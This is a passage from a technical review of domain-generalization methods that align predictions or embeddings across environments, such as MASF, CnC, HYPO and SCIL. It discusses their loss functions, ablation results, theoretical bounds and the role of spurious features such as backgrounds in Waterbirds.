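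In *Domain Generalization via Semi-supervised Meta Learning*, Sharifi-Noghabi, Asghari and colleagues (2020) make a similar objection to prediction alignment, that similar predictions do not necessarily mean similar features. Their method, DGSML, instead compares distances between class means in the embedding. But prediction alignment leaves features free to differ in directions that the current head ignores. Useful information can also survive in those directions, whereas a distance penalty on the whole embedding would shrink it.

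### Penalties with a fixed target

Many methods stop the gradient on one side of the divergence, so that one prediction is a fixed target and only the other moves. With the lake gull as the target, the forest gull's prediction improves without the divergence pulling the lake gull's down. If the roles are reversed, the lake gull's prediction moves towards the forest gull's less certain one.

*Cross-Domain Ensemble Distillation for Domain Generalization* (Lee, Kim and Kwak, 2022) uses an average as the target instead of choosing between examples. For each class in a training batch, its method, XDED, averages the logits of all examples, whatever their environment, and converts the average into probabilities $\bar p$ at temperature 4. It then minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,p_i)$ for every example *i* of the class, with an alignment weight of 5. Lee and colleagues stop the gradient at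 $\bar p$ to keep the model from falling into trivial solutions. This changes the path of training, but the solutions with zero penalty stay the same and include constant predictions.

They also measured the entropy of the predictions, which is lower when the model is more certain. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, with the cartoons of PACS as the unseen environment. Ordinary training gave an average entropy of 0.01 on the training images and an accuracy of 75.9% on the cartoons. Predictions with such low entropy are nearly certain, so a KL penalty without a temperature has almost no gradient. XDED raised the entropy to 0.38 and the accuracy to 81.7%. OfficeHome is a dataset of 65 everyday object classes in four styles. With its clip art as the unseen environment, XDED raised entropy from 0.25 to 0.92 and accuracy from 49.4% to 55.2%.

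It is unclear how much of this gain comes from agreement across environments. Lee and colleagues argue that higher entropy is itself useful because it leads training to flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. They found that XDED reduced the distance between the training environments and the unseen one, while other methods for finding flat minima did not, which suggests that alignment contributes to the gain. But they also report large gains after training on a single environment, where there are no cross-environment pairs to align. Their full method standardises image style as well, so those gains may not come from the softer predictions alone.

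*Feature Stylization and Domain-aware Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2021) uses temperature in the opposite way. It compares the predictions for an image and a restyled version of it, and sharpens the original prediction so that the restyled one will have low entropy. This gives the restyled image a clearer target but moves both predictions towards the range where the penalty becomes small.

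### MASF

*Domain Generalization via Model-Agnostic Learning of Semantic Features* (Dou, Castro and colleagues, 2019) introduced MASF, a method that combines a KL loss on predictions with a distance-based loss on embeddings. MASF also uses meta-learning, which here means training the network so that an update on some environments improves its behaviour on others.

Each iteration on PACS begins by dividing the three training environments at random into two "meta-train" environments and one "meta-test" environment. The network takes one trial gradient step on the classification loss from the meta-train environments. With ψ for the encoder's parameters, θ for the head's and α for the step size, the trial parameters are

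$$(\psi',\theta')=(\psi,\theta)-\alpha\nabla L_{\text{task}}(\text{meta-train};\psi,\theta).$$

Using the trial encoder, MASF averages the embeddings of each class *c* in each environment *k* to get a mean vector $\bar z_c^{(k)}$. The trial head turns this mean into a softened prediction at a temperature τ above 1:

$$s_c^{(k)}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(h_{\theta'}(\bar z_c^{(k)})/\tau\big).$$

The predictions for all classes in one environment form what Dou and colleagues call a soft confusion matrix. Its row for "dog" might give some probability to "horse" and almost none to "house". The global loss is the symmetrised KL divergence between the matrices of a meta-train environment *i* and a meta-test environment *j*, averaged over the *C* classes:

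$$\ell_{\text{global}}=\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\tfrac12\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(s_c^{(i)}\|s_c^{(j)}\big)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(s_c^{(j)}\|s_c^{(i)}\big)\Big].$$

In preliminary experiments, replacing the KL divergence with the JS divergence did not significantly change the results. Using class means matters more than the choice of divergence. With a linear head, the prediction for a class's mean embedding depends only on the average output for that class. In the two-feature model, comparing those averages penalised a change in the cue but did not penalise the noisy stable feature.

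Agreement between class means does not make individual examples of a class lie close together, so MASF adds a local loss. On PACS this is a triplet loss, which compares an anchor *a* with a positive *p* of the same class and a negative *n* of another class:

$$\ell_{\text{local}}=\max\big\{0,\ \|e_a-e_p\|^2-\|e_a-e_n\|^2+\xi\big\}.$$

The loss is zero once the squared distance to the negative exceeds the squared distance to the positive by the margin ξ. For PACS, Dou and colleagues chose it over a loss that draws each class to a single point, which they thought might be too restrictive for environments with very different styles. The vectors *e* come from a small extra network on top of the encoder. In early experiments, they applied this kind of loss directly to the encoder's features, but it constrained the other losses too heavily and reduced accuracy in unseen environments.

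At the end of each iteration, MASF adds the global loss (weight 1) and the local loss (weight 0.005) to the classification loss. It then updates the original parameters using the gradient of this sum, differentiating through the trial step. MASF trains the extra network on the local loss alone.

On PACS with AlexNet, an older image network, MASF raised average accuracy in the unseen environment from 71.70% to 75.21%. The largest gain was on sketches, from 61.13% to 67.33%, and the smallest on photographs, from 89.20% to 90.68%. Stronger networks gained less: the average improvement was 1.8 points with ResNet-18 and 1.5 points with the larger ResNet-50. Dou and colleagues also tested every combination of the three components with AlexNet:

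| Meta-learning | KL loss | Triplet loss | Sketches | Average of four environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 61.13 | 71.70 |
| yes | no | no | 59.89 | 72.52 |
| no | yes | no | 60.11 | 72.60 |
| no | no | yes | 63.02 | 73.22 |
| no | yes | yes | 64.73 | 73.88 |
| yes | yes | no | 63.54 | 73.93 |
| yes | no | yes | 64.97 | 74.02 |
| yes | yes | yes | 67.33 | 75.21 |

Removing the KL loss from the full method lowers performance by 1.19 points, compared with 1.28 for the triplet loss and 1.33 for meta-learning. No single component accounts for most of the gain.

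Sharifi-Noghabi and colleagues later reran MASF with 20% to 95% of the labels withheld. On PACS with AlexNet, MASF averaged 66.63%, compared with 62.50% for ERM and 64.44% for DGSML, so they also found an advantage over ERM. On VLCS, which combines four photograph collections, the averages were 69.20% for MASF, 68.50% for ERM and 70.84% for DGSML. With 95% of the VLCS labels withheld, MASF fell slightly below ERM, perhaps because a mean over very few examples is a poor estimate. These results do not show whether aligning predictions or embeddings is better, since DGSML also learned from the unlabelled images and MASF could not.

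### Whether the wrong classes should agree

A KL penalty compares the whole probability vector, including the probabilities of the wrong classes. Suppose a network assigns "dog" a probability of 0.8 for each of two dog photographs. For the first, it assigns 0.15 to "horse" and 0.05 to "house", and for the second, 0.05 to "horse" and 0.15 to "house". The KL divergence between the two predictions is 0.11 nats, although the network is equally sure of the right answer in both.

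Dou and colleagues see this as a reason to use the penalty. They expect a dog to be easier to mistake for a horse than for a house in any visual style, including cartoons, so a network that keeps such relationships stable should transfer better. During training, they tracked the divergence between a training environment and the unseen one, and found that these relationships did not converge without an explicit loss.

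*Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* takes the opposite view for pairs that share only a label. Such a pair has the same content for one class, so matching the probabilities of all classes is not justified. It proposes comparing only the labelled class, for example through

$$\big[p_y(x_i)-p_y(x_j)\big]^2,$$

which is zero for the two dogs. Its main method compares how much each feature contributes to the logit of the labelled class, and it reports better results than consistency methods that treat all classes alike. On iWildCam, a collection of wildlife camera images, ERM scored 30.2 on a measure that averages over species (macro F1). Adding augmented copies of the images to the training set gave 33.8, and using the copies as pairs with the new penalty gave 36.4.

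*Domain Generalization via Selective Consistency Regularization for Time Series Classification* (2022) falls between the two. It aligns average logits by class but gives more weight to pairs of similar environments, on the grounds that aligning dissimilar ones can produce inaccurate class relationships. In PACS, sketches may be one such dissimilar environment. Dou and colleagues found that sketch embeddings stayed further from those of art paintings and cartoons even when all three were training environments.

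### ReLIC

Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms*, apply the KL divergence without class labels. Their method, ReLIC, treats every image as its own class and uses augmentations, such as crops and colour changes, in place of environments. For image *i* under augmentation *a*, the network estimates which image in a batch under augmentation *b* is the same one:

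$$p^{ab}_{ij}\propto\exp\big(s(x_i^a,x_j^b)/\tau\big),$$

where *s* measures the similarity of two embeddings. An ordinary contrastive loss rewards a high probability for the correct image. ReLIC adds a KL penalty between the distributions that different pairs of augmentations produce, so an image's similarity to every other image in the batch should also stay the same.

Mitrovic and colleagues trained an encoder on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, then froze it and trained a linear classifier on top. With the same architecture and augmentations, ReLIC reached 70.3% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR, which uses only the contrastive loss. The difference was larger when the test images differed from the training photographs. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the same kinds of objects, ReLIC's error was 77.4% and SimCLR's was 81.7%, though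 a network trained with labels had an error of only 63.9%. On corrupted images, ReLIC's error score was 76.4 and SimCLR's was 87.5. ReLIC's embeddings also formed tighter clusters for each ImageNet class, relative to the distance between classes, even though the encoder was trained without class labels.

The theory behind ReLIC assumes that an image's content and style are statistically independent. Waterbirds violates this assumption because the bird and the background are correlated. Mitrovic and colleagues also note that the choice of augmentations determines what counts as style. Cropping and recolouring an image will rarely turn a lake into a forest, so the KL penalty does little to remove the background from the representation.

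*Pushing the limits of self-supervised ResNets* (Tomasev, Bica and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with ReLICv2, a successor that sometimes removes the background from an image and compares more views of each one. After 100 passes through ImageNet, the original ReLIC scored 61.1%, below SimCLR's 64.5%. With the extra views and background removal, SimCLR rose to 66.2% and ReLICv2 reached 67.5%. The KL penalty became useful when the views varied the cue, much as alignment in the two-feature model worked when the cue changed between environments. However, accuracy dropped with more than two small crops per image, and Tomasev and colleagues warn that different crops may hide different important features, which an invariant representation then fails to encode.

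### Consistent predictions under class imbalance

When environments contain the classes in different proportions, a penalty on individual pairs gives most of its weight to the common classes. Cao, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains*, deal with this by averaging predictions first. Their method, NDCL, computes the mean prediction $\mu_k^d$ for each class *k* in each environment *d*, so that every combination counts once however many images it has. It then applies a contrastive loss to these means instead of a KL divergence. For each mean $\mu_i$, with *P*(*i*) for the means of the same class in other environments and *A*(*i*) for all other means, the loss is

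$$-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\ln\frac{\exp s(\mu_i,\mu_p)}{\sum_{a\in A(i)}\exp s(\mu_i,\mu_a)},$$

where *s* is cosine similarity.

Constant predictions no longer minimize the penalty. With three environments and seven classes, a network that gives the same prediction for every example has a loss of ln 20, or 3.00, per mean, compared with 2.15 for a network that is certain and correct on every example.

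NDCL also includes a second contrastive loss, on individual predictions, that mainly pushes different classes apart, and a weighted classification loss that emphasises the hard examples of each class. On a mildly imbalanced version of PACS, NDCL reached 85.7%, compared with 82.2% for ERM and 84.3% for the best of the other methods. Cao and colleagues then removed parts of the method on two imbalanced versions of OfficeHome. In one, the same few classes are common in every environment, while in the other, both the common classes and the environments' sizes vary.

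| Version of NDCL | Same imbalance everywhere | Different imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46.1 | 52.3 |
| Without the loss on mean predictions | 47.9 | 53.4 |
| Without the loss that separates classes | 46.1 | 51.7 |
| Full method | 49.0 | 55.7 |

The consistency loss added 1.1 points in the first setting and 2.3 in the second, where the environments differ more. But without the loss that separates classes, the method did no better than ERM. In the first setting, consistency also raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 27.4% to 30.5% but lowered it on the most common ones from 76.6% to 71.6%.

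### KL and contrastive alignment on the same data

No dedicated study seems to compare KL and contrastive alignment with the same network, the same pairs and equal tuning. ReLIC differs from SimCLR by adding a KL penalty to a contrastive loss, and *Feature Stylization and Domain-aware Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* combines both kinds of loss.

The MASF ablation comes closest to a direct comparison of the two losses, because it includes each one on its own without meta-learning. The triplet loss averaged 73.22% and the KL loss 72.60%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the sketch environment, where the triplet loss scored 1.9 points above ERM and the KL loss 1.0 point below it. On art, cartoons and photographs, both losses beat ERM and were within about half a point of each other.

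This is weak evidence for preferring embeddings to predictions, because the two runs differ in more than where alignment acts. The KL loss compared class means, while the triplet loss compared individual examples and used its own extra network. Dou and colleagues also chose the triplet loss's weight to bring it to a scale similar to the other losses, not to find the best setting for each loss alone.

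## Aligning embeddings with contrastive losses

Unlike MASF's triplet loss, the supervised contrastive loss compares each anchor with many positives and negatives at once and has no margin. Khosla and colleagues introduced it in 2020 for ordinary classification, choosing positives and negatives by class alone. Used that way, it does little to suppress a spurious feature, because its value for alignment depends on which examples it compares.

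### The loss at one anchor

The network first divides each embedding by its length, so every embedding *z* lies on a sphere of radius 1. The dot product of two embeddings is then the cosine of the angle between them, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. This normalisation means that an encoder cannot lower the loss by shrinking its embeddings, as it can with a plain distance. For an anchor $z$ with *M* positives $z_m^+$ and *N* negatives $z_n^-$, the loss is

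$$L(z)=-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ln\frac{\exp(z^{\top}z_m^+/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{M}\exp(z^{\top}z_k^+/\tau)+\sum_{n=1}^{N}\exp(z^{\top}z_n^-/\tau)}.$$

With one positive at similarity $s^+$ and one negative at similarity $s^-$, it reduces to

$$L=\ln\big(1+e^{(s^--s^+)/\tau}\big).$$

Suppose the anchor is the gull on the lake, the positive is the gull in the forest and the negative is a landbird on the lake. Early in training the encoder relies on the background, so $s^+ = 0.5$ and $s^- = 0.8$. At a temperature τ of 0.1, the exponent is 3 and the loss is 3.05. The gradient with respect to each similarity has magnitude 9.5, and a descent step raises $s^+$ and lowers $s^-$. Once training has moved the similarities to 0.9 and 0.1, the exponent is −8, the loss is 0.0003 and the gradient is close to zero.

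The losses in the two cases differ so sharply because the temperature is low. At τ = 1 they would be 0.85 and 0.37, and even a perfect arrangement, with similarities of 1 and −1, would have a loss of 0.13. A low temperature also concentrates the gradient on the negatives nearest the anchor. If one negative has a similarity of 0.8 and another 0.2, the nearer one receives about 400 times as much gradient at τ = 0.1.

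As with NDCL's loss, mapping every image to one point does not minimise the penalty. It gives a penalty of ln(*M* + *N*), compared with about ln *M* for well-separated classes. But the penalty does not discourage each class from collapsing to its own point.

### Choosing the pairs

A small illustrative model makes the effect of the pairs explicit. Let each embedding have three components, one for the bird, one for the background and one that is the same for every image:

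$$z=(\pm\sqrt b,\ \pm\sqrt s,\ \sqrt c),\qquad b+s+c=1.$$

The sign of the bird component gives the class, and the sign of the background component gives the environment. The loss falls as the gap $s^+-s^-$ grows. With the gull in the forest as the positive and the landbird on the lake as the negative, this gap is

$$(b-s+c)-(-b+s+c)=2(b-s).$$

Training on this pair strengthens the bird component and weakens the background component, while the constant component cancels. If the positive is another gull on the lake and the negative is a landbird in the forest, the gap becomes 2(*b* + *s*), and the background lowers the loss as much as the bird does.

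Sampling by class alone mostly produces the unhelpful comparison. In Waterbirds, 95% of each class has its usual background, so about 90% of comparisons (0.95 × 0.95) are of this kind when the anchor also has its usual background. Only 0.25% discourage reliance on the background. The remaining 9.5% have a gap of 2*b*, which the background does not affect.

The squared distance between the two gulls in the model is 4*s*. Minimising it removes the background but does not affect *b*, so an encoder that ignores the bird achieves an equally low distance. A contrastive loss on the right pairs directly rewards the bird component.

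### Correct-N-Contrast

Building these pairs requires knowing each image's background, which many datasets do not record. Correct-N-Contrast (CnC), by Zhang and colleagues, infers the background from the mistakes of an ordinary network. CnC still needs labels for the spurious feature in the validation set to choose hyperparameters.

The first stage trains a network by ERM, with strong weight decay or early stopping to keep it from memorising the exceptions, so its predictions closely follow the background. Zhang and colleagues also tried grouping the images by clustering the last hidden layer's outputs into as many clusters as classes, which worked better than using the predicted labels. The inferred groups matched the true background on 94.7% of Waterbirds images and the true gender on 84.0% of CelebA images.

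Next, CnC builds each batch around an anchor, such as a waterbird that the first network classified correctly, probably because it was on water. The positives are waterbirds that the network misclassified as landbirds, and the negatives are landbirds that it misclassified as waterbirds. CnC then makes one of the positives the anchor and draws new negatives to match it.

The second stage trains a new network with the same architecture on these batches. The contrastive loss is computed on the normalised encoder outputs, while the unnormalised outputs go to the classifier head for the cross-entropy loss. Both losses update the encoder.

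Errors in the first stage carry over to the second. On a five-class version of Colored MNIST, Zhang and colleagues replaced a share of the true colour labels at random. Their method's worst-group accuracy fell from 80.6% with no labels replaced to 76.5% with 1% replaced and 53.2% with 25% replaced. The accuracy of Just Train Twice (JTT), which gives extra weight to images that a first network misclassified, fell further, from 78.4% to 70.2% and 43.6%.

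### A bound on the worst-group gap

Zhang and colleagues also prove a link between alignment and worst-group performance. For class *y*, let $A(y)$ be the average distance between embeddings from two of its groups, taking the pair of groups that lie furthest apart. Assume that the weight matrix of the linear head has norm at most *B*, that the loss changes by at most $C_1$ per unit change in the head's output, and that it never exceeds $C_2$. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

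$$L_{\text{worst}}(y)-L_{\text{avg}}(y)\le B\,C_1\,A(y)+\max_g C_2\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(|G_y|/\delta)}{n_g}},$$

where $|G_y|$ is the number of groups in the class and $n_g$ the number of training images in group *g*. The proof begins with two images of the same class. They share a label, so their losses differ only because their outputs do, by at most $BC_1$ times the distance between their embeddings. Averaging over all pairs from two groups bounds the difference between the groups' training losses. The square-root term accounts for the step from the training images to the whole population.

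That term is large for small groups. With the 56 waterbirds on land and δ = 0.05, it equals 0.73 $C_2$, so it alone allows a gap of 73% of the largest possible loss. The step also uses Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes the network does not depend on the sample. But a network trained on those 56 images can memorise them, as the ERM network in the Waterbirds experiments did.

The bound also limits only the gap between groups. An encoder that maps every example to one point has $A(y)=0$ but performs equally badly on every group. The distance means little without *B*, because dividing the embeddings by ten and multiplying the head's weights by ten shrinks the distance tenfold without changing any prediction. A low alignment distance is useful when the average loss is also low and the head's weights stay moderate.

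### Results and their cost

Zhang and colleagues tested CnC on four datasets. In their version of Colored MNIST, 99.5% of the training digits have the colour associated with their class, while the test colours are random. The task in CivilComments is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the spurious features are mentions of eight demographic identities. Each cell below gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

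| Method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0 / 20.1 | 62.6 / 97.3 | 47.7 / 94.9 | 58.6 / 92.1 |
| PGI | 73.5 / 88.5 | 79.5 / 95.5 | 85.3 / 87.3 | – |
| JTT | 74.5 / 90.2 | 83.8 / 89.3 | 81.5 / 88.1 | 69.3 / 91.1 |
| CnC | 77.4 / 90.9 | 88.5 / 90.9 | 88.8 / 89.9 | 68.9 / 81.7 |
| Group DRO | 78.5 / 90.6 | 89.9 / 92.0 | 88.9 / 93.9 | 69.8 / 89.0 |

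Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group and uses the true group labels during training. CnC trains without these labels, and its worst-group accuracy was within 1.4 points of group DRO's on every dataset. But its average accuracy was lower than ERM's by 6.4 points on Waterbirds, 5.0 on CelebA and 10.4 on CivilComments. On CivilComments, JTT matched CnC's worst-group accuracy with an average accuracy only one point below ERM's.

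Wrongly inferred groups caused part of the loss in average accuracy. When CnC used the true group labels, its average accuracy rose from 90.9% to 92.4% on Waterbirds and from 89.9% to 92.6% on CelebA. Its worst-group accuracies were then 90.1% and 89.2%, slightly higher than group DRO's.

Predictive Group Invariance (PGI) applies a KL penalty to predictions for same-class examples from different inferred groups. Its worst-group accuracy was 3.5 to 9.0 points below CnC's, though on Waterbirds its average accuracy was 4.6 points higher. This comparison does not isolate the effect of using KL rather than contrastive alignment, because PGI also infers its groups differently, by searching for those that most violate the IRM condition.

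Zhang and colleagues also ran domain-adversarial training, using inferred groups as environments. When the environments corresponded to the two backgrounds, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 37.4%, compared with 62.6% for ERM. Marginal matching is expected to fail here because class proportions differ sharply between the backgrounds. When the environments separated usual from unusual combinations of bird and background, worst-group accuracy reached 67.3%, still 21 points below CnC.

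Contrastive methods often add a small network, called a projection head, after the encoder and apply the loss to its output, which lets the encoder keep information that the loss would otherwise remove. Adding one to CnC lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 88.5% to 82.4% and average accuracy from 90.9% to 88.7%. Dou and colleagues had found the opposite with MASF, whose distance-based loss did harm when applied directly to the encoder. A possible reason is that the Waterbirds pairs differ mainly in a pasted background, whereas the styles in PACS also change the object.

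Training the encoder on the contrastive loss alone, then freezing it and training the head, gave 84.0% worst-group accuracy. If the encoder stayed trainable in that last step, cross-entropy undid the contrastive training and brought back a large accuracy gap between groups. Training with both losses throughout was less sensitive to their balance. On Colored MNIST, worst-group accuracy was 70.4% with the contrastive weight λ at 0.2 and between 74.2% and 77.4% for values from 0.4 to 0.9. Average accuracy stayed between 88.0% and 89.9% across the whole range, so increasing λ did not clearly reduce it there.

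### Replacing the contrastive loss with a distance

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues replaced CnC's contrastive loss with the Euclidean distance between anchors and positives and kept the rest of the method. They report that both average and worst-group accuracy fell. In their table, however, the distance loss's worst-group accuracy is higher than its average accuracy on both datasets (88.9% against 82.3% on Waterbirds, 85.9% against 82.3% on CelebA), which is impossible. The printed values would also mean that worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose slightly, which contradicts the text. The two columns were most likely swapped. The table below reverses the swap and gives the last three measures in units of 0.1.

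| Dataset and loss | Worst group | Average | Distance between groups | Information about class | Information about spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, distance | 82.3 | 88.9 | 2.16 | 2.52 | 3.27 |
| Waterbirds, contrastive | 88.5 | 90.9 | 6.02 | 3.56 | 0.02 |
| CelebA, distance | 82.3 | 85.9 | 2.59 | 2.00 | 1.59 |
| CelebA, contrastive | 88.8 | 89.9 | 3.00 | 2.44 | 1.45 |

On this reading, the distance loss lowered worst-group accuracy by 6.2 points on Waterbirds and 6.5 on CelebA, and average accuracy by 2.0 and 4.0 points. On both datasets, the embeddings contained less information about the class. On Waterbirds, they also contained much more information about the background, although the loss brought the groups almost three times closer together. On CelebA, the difference in information about gender is smaller than the variation between runs.

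Closer embeddings can hold more information about the background because shrinking embeddings reduces the distance between them without removing information. Zhang and colleagues define their distance on unnormalised embeddings, so an encoder could reduce it this way while keeping the relative positions of lake and forest images. They attribute the contrastive loss's advantage to its negatives, images of another class with the same background, which force the encoder to find a difference other than the background. But replacing the contrastive loss changed the form of the loss as well as removing the negatives, so this experiment cannot separate the two effects.

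Another experiment keeps the contrastive loss and changes only the sampling, so it gives better evidence about the effect of the pairs. In the table, "prediction" means the first network's prediction, which is used as a proxy for the background or gender.

| Positives | Negatives | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group | Background information, Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same class | Other class | 62.3 | 61.5 | 4.84 |
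| Same class, other prediction | Other class | 82.2 | 79.2 | 1.60 |
| Same class, other prediction | Same prediction | 86.1 | 75.0 | 0.16 |
| Same class, other prediction | Other class, same prediction | 88.5 | 88.8 | 0.02 |

Sampling by class alone performed about as well as ERM on Waterbirds, as expected from the small model. Choosing better positives added 20 points, and restricting the negatives to the same inferred background added another 6 points. The method in the third row gives unstable results on CelebA, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Its negatives can include examples from the anchor's own class, which the loss pushes away from the anchor.

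The distance between groups barely reflects these differences. On Waterbirds, the distance was 6.93 with sampling by class and 6.02 with CnC's sampling, while worst-group accuracy differed by 26 points. The choice of pairs had a much larger effect than the choice between a contrastive loss and a distance-based loss.

### Class prototypes on a sphere

Bai, Ming and colleagues (2024), in *HYPO*, replace comparisons between examples with comparisons to a prototype, one vector $\mu_c$ for each class *c*. With *n* training examples and *C* classes, their loss is

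$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{\exp(z_i^{\top}\mu_{y_i}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C}\exp(z_i^{\top}\mu_j/\tau)}+\frac1C\sum_{i=1}^{C}\ln\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(\mu_i^{\top}\mu_j/\tau).$$

The first term draws each example towards its class prototype and away from the other prototypes, and the second spreads the prototypes over the sphere. For the seven classes of PACS, the most even arrangement gives every pair of prototypes a similarity of −1/6. Each prototype is a moving average, updated with each new embedding *z* of its class to 0.95 times its old value plus 0.05 times *z*, then rescaled to length 1. At test time, the model assigns an image to the class with the nearest prototype.

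Examples from every environment gather around the same prototype, which brings the environments' distributions closer together. But the prototype is an average over the training data, so it reflects any imbalances in that data. In the three-component model with the Waterbirds proportions, the average waterbird has 90% of the lake's background component (0.95 − 0.05), so relying on the background brings the embedding closer to the correct prototype for 95% of images. When training on several environments, HYPO gives more weight to negative pairs from the same environment, such as a dog and an elephant in art paintings, which should reduce this effect.

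With a ResNet-50, HYPO scored 88.0% on PACS, compared with 85.5% for ERM. On OfficeHome, HYPO scored 71.7% and ERM 67.6%. On VLCS, HYPO's 78.2% was above ERM's 77.5% but slightly below Deep CORAL's 78.8%. PCL, an earlier prototype method, scored 86.3% on PACS. Most of HYPO's advantage over PCL came from cartoons and sketches, and the gap shrank to 0.3 points when both methods averaged their weights over training.

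None of these datasets has a deliberately added spurious cue, so the gains do not show that HYPO removes one. Some of the benefit also does not come from matching environments, since HYPO outperformed ERM even when the training set had only one environment. After training on clean images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, HYPO classified images with Gaussian noise at 85.21% accuracy, compared with 78.09% for ERM.

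To support the method, Bai and colleagues bound its extra error in unseen environments in two steps. First, if the average similarity between examples and their prototypes is at least 1 − ε, each class's embeddings vary between training environments by at most order $\varepsilon^{1/3}$, plus terms for sample size and the flexibility of the network. An earlier theorem by Ye and colleagues then bounds the extra error by a power of this variation, with exponent $a^2/(a+d)^2$, where *a* is a positive constant and *d* is the dimension of the embedding.

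With 512 dimensions, as in the PACS experiments, and an illustrative *a* = 10, the exponent is about 0.0004. Reducing the variation a thousandfold would lower the bound by only 0.25%, so the guarantee is unlikely to explain the measured gains. The theorem also assumes that the classes are sufficiently separated, which is why the loss includes the term that spreads the prototypes.

### Clusters in place of mistakes

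CnC needs a first network that makes informative mistakes. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) point out in *Out of Spuriousity* that a network with nearly perfect training accuracy makes too few, and that stopping training early to avoid this requires access to the training process. Their method, PRUSC, starts from a fully trained network. It clusters the last hidden layer's embeddings with k-means and treats the clusters as signs of spurious features.

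They examined this assumption on a CelebA network with 95% training accuracy on hair colour. Among people without blond hair, young people and people with beards occupied different regions of the embedding, even though the network was trained without age or beard labels. The k-means clusters closely matched these attributes. PRUSC can therefore address several spurious features at once, whereas a two-way split into correct and incorrect predictions merges them.

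The contrastive loss then pulls examples of a class together and pushes apart examples that appear to share a spurious feature. PRUSC leaves the trained weights unchanged and learns which ones to keep, with a penalty on the number kept, to produce a smaller network inside the original. Le and colleagues illustrate this on two interlocking crescents of points, where the horizontal position almost determines the class. Ordinary training produced a nearly vertical boundary. Training with the contrastive loss while removing half the weights produced a curved boundary that also used the vertical position.

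PRUSC reportedly achieves higher worst-group accuracy than other methods without group labels on Waterbirds, CelebA and a set of skin-lesion photographs, and it does not need group labels for validation either. But a cluster can also form around a stable feature, such as the shape that distinguishes gulls from pelicans, and pulling such clusters together would remove that feature.

### Penalising the environment directly

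*Supervised Contrastive Learning of Environment-Invariant Representations* (Makino, Park et al., 2025) uses recorded environment labels and a separate penalty. Its method, Supervised Contrastive Invariance Learning (SCIL), trains one embedding with a contrastive loss on the class and an auxiliary embedding with a contrastive loss on the environment. A third term, with weight α, penalises the class embedding for matching an anchor differently to examples from its own environment than to examples from others. This term ignores class labels, so it shares the weakness of marginal matching when class proportions differ across environments.

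Makino and colleagues analyse exactly what this term constrains. For anchor *i*, let $\mu_i^+$ be the mean embedding of the other examples from its environment and $\mu_i^-$ the mean of the examples from different environments. For a batch of size *B*, the penalty equals

$$\frac{B-1}{2B^2}\sum_i\big|\delta_i-2\rho_i\Lambda_i\big|,\qquad \delta_i=\frac1\tau\,z_i^{\top}(\mu_i^--\mu_i^+).$$

Here $\rho_i$ measures how much the two groups differ in size, and $\Lambda_i$ is positive and reflects how weakly the anchor matches the average example. $\delta_i$ depends on the two groups' embeddings only through their means (first moments).

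Embeddings can have the same mean in every environment and still depend on the environment. Suppose the embeddings from one hospital are split equally between the east and west points of a circle, and those from another between the north and south points. Both means are at the centre, so $\delta_i$ is almost zero for every anchor in a large batch, yet the hospital can be identified from the position of any image.

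With more than two environments, equal means do not bring the penalty to zero. For three equally common environments ($\rho_i$ = 1/3) and a batch of 2,048, the penalty is zero only if each anchor is more similar to the other environments than to its own, by at least 0.46 on average. No embedding can achieve this for a whole batch. If $m_e$ and $m_f$ are the mean embeddings of two environments, the average similarity is $|m_e|^2$ or $|m_f|^2$ within them and $m_e^{\top}m_f$ between them. Since $|m_e-m_f|^2$ cannot be negative, similarity within environments is on average at least as high as between them, apart from a tiny correction for not comparing an image with itself. The penalty therefore keeps pushing images away from others of the same environment, even when the means are equal.

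On a version of Colored MNIST with ten digits and white test images, raising α from 0 to 192 increased test accuracy from 25.5% to 82.9%. On Camelyon17, which contains tissue images from five hospitals, accuracy in an unseen hospital rose from 61.9% to 72.7%. Makino and colleagues chose 192 after looking at the test results. Choosing α by validation accuracy on the training environments gives α = 0, which scored below ERM on both datasets. The researchers found no improvement on PACS or VLCS, where models that do better in the training environments also tend to do better in new ones.

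They also applied SCIL to 26 million images of cells with 5,050 genetic perturbations, photographed in 34 wells. SCIL's embeddings predicted which genes belong to the same protein complex better than the other methods tested, and a linear classifier was worse at identifying the well from them. A linear classifier is good at detecting differences between means, which the penalty also acts on, so the embeddings may still contain information about the well that this test would miss.

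## Choosing which examples to align

Two images of the same class can have different stable features. Mahajan and colleagues constructed an example in which aligning same-class images produces the wrong representation because of this difference.

### A counterexample to same-class matching

The input consists of two numbers, $x_1 = x_c + \alpha_d$ and $x_2 = \alpha_d$. The stable feature $x_c$ determines the label, which is 1 when $x_c \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. The offset $\alpha_d$ depends only on the environment. For illustration, $x_c$ could be a patient's true blood value and $\alpha_d$ the error of a hospital's instrument. Within each class, values are spread evenly over these ranges:

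| Environment | Offset | $x_c$, class 1 | $x_c$, class 0 | $x_1$, class 1 | $x_1$, class 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Training 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Test | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

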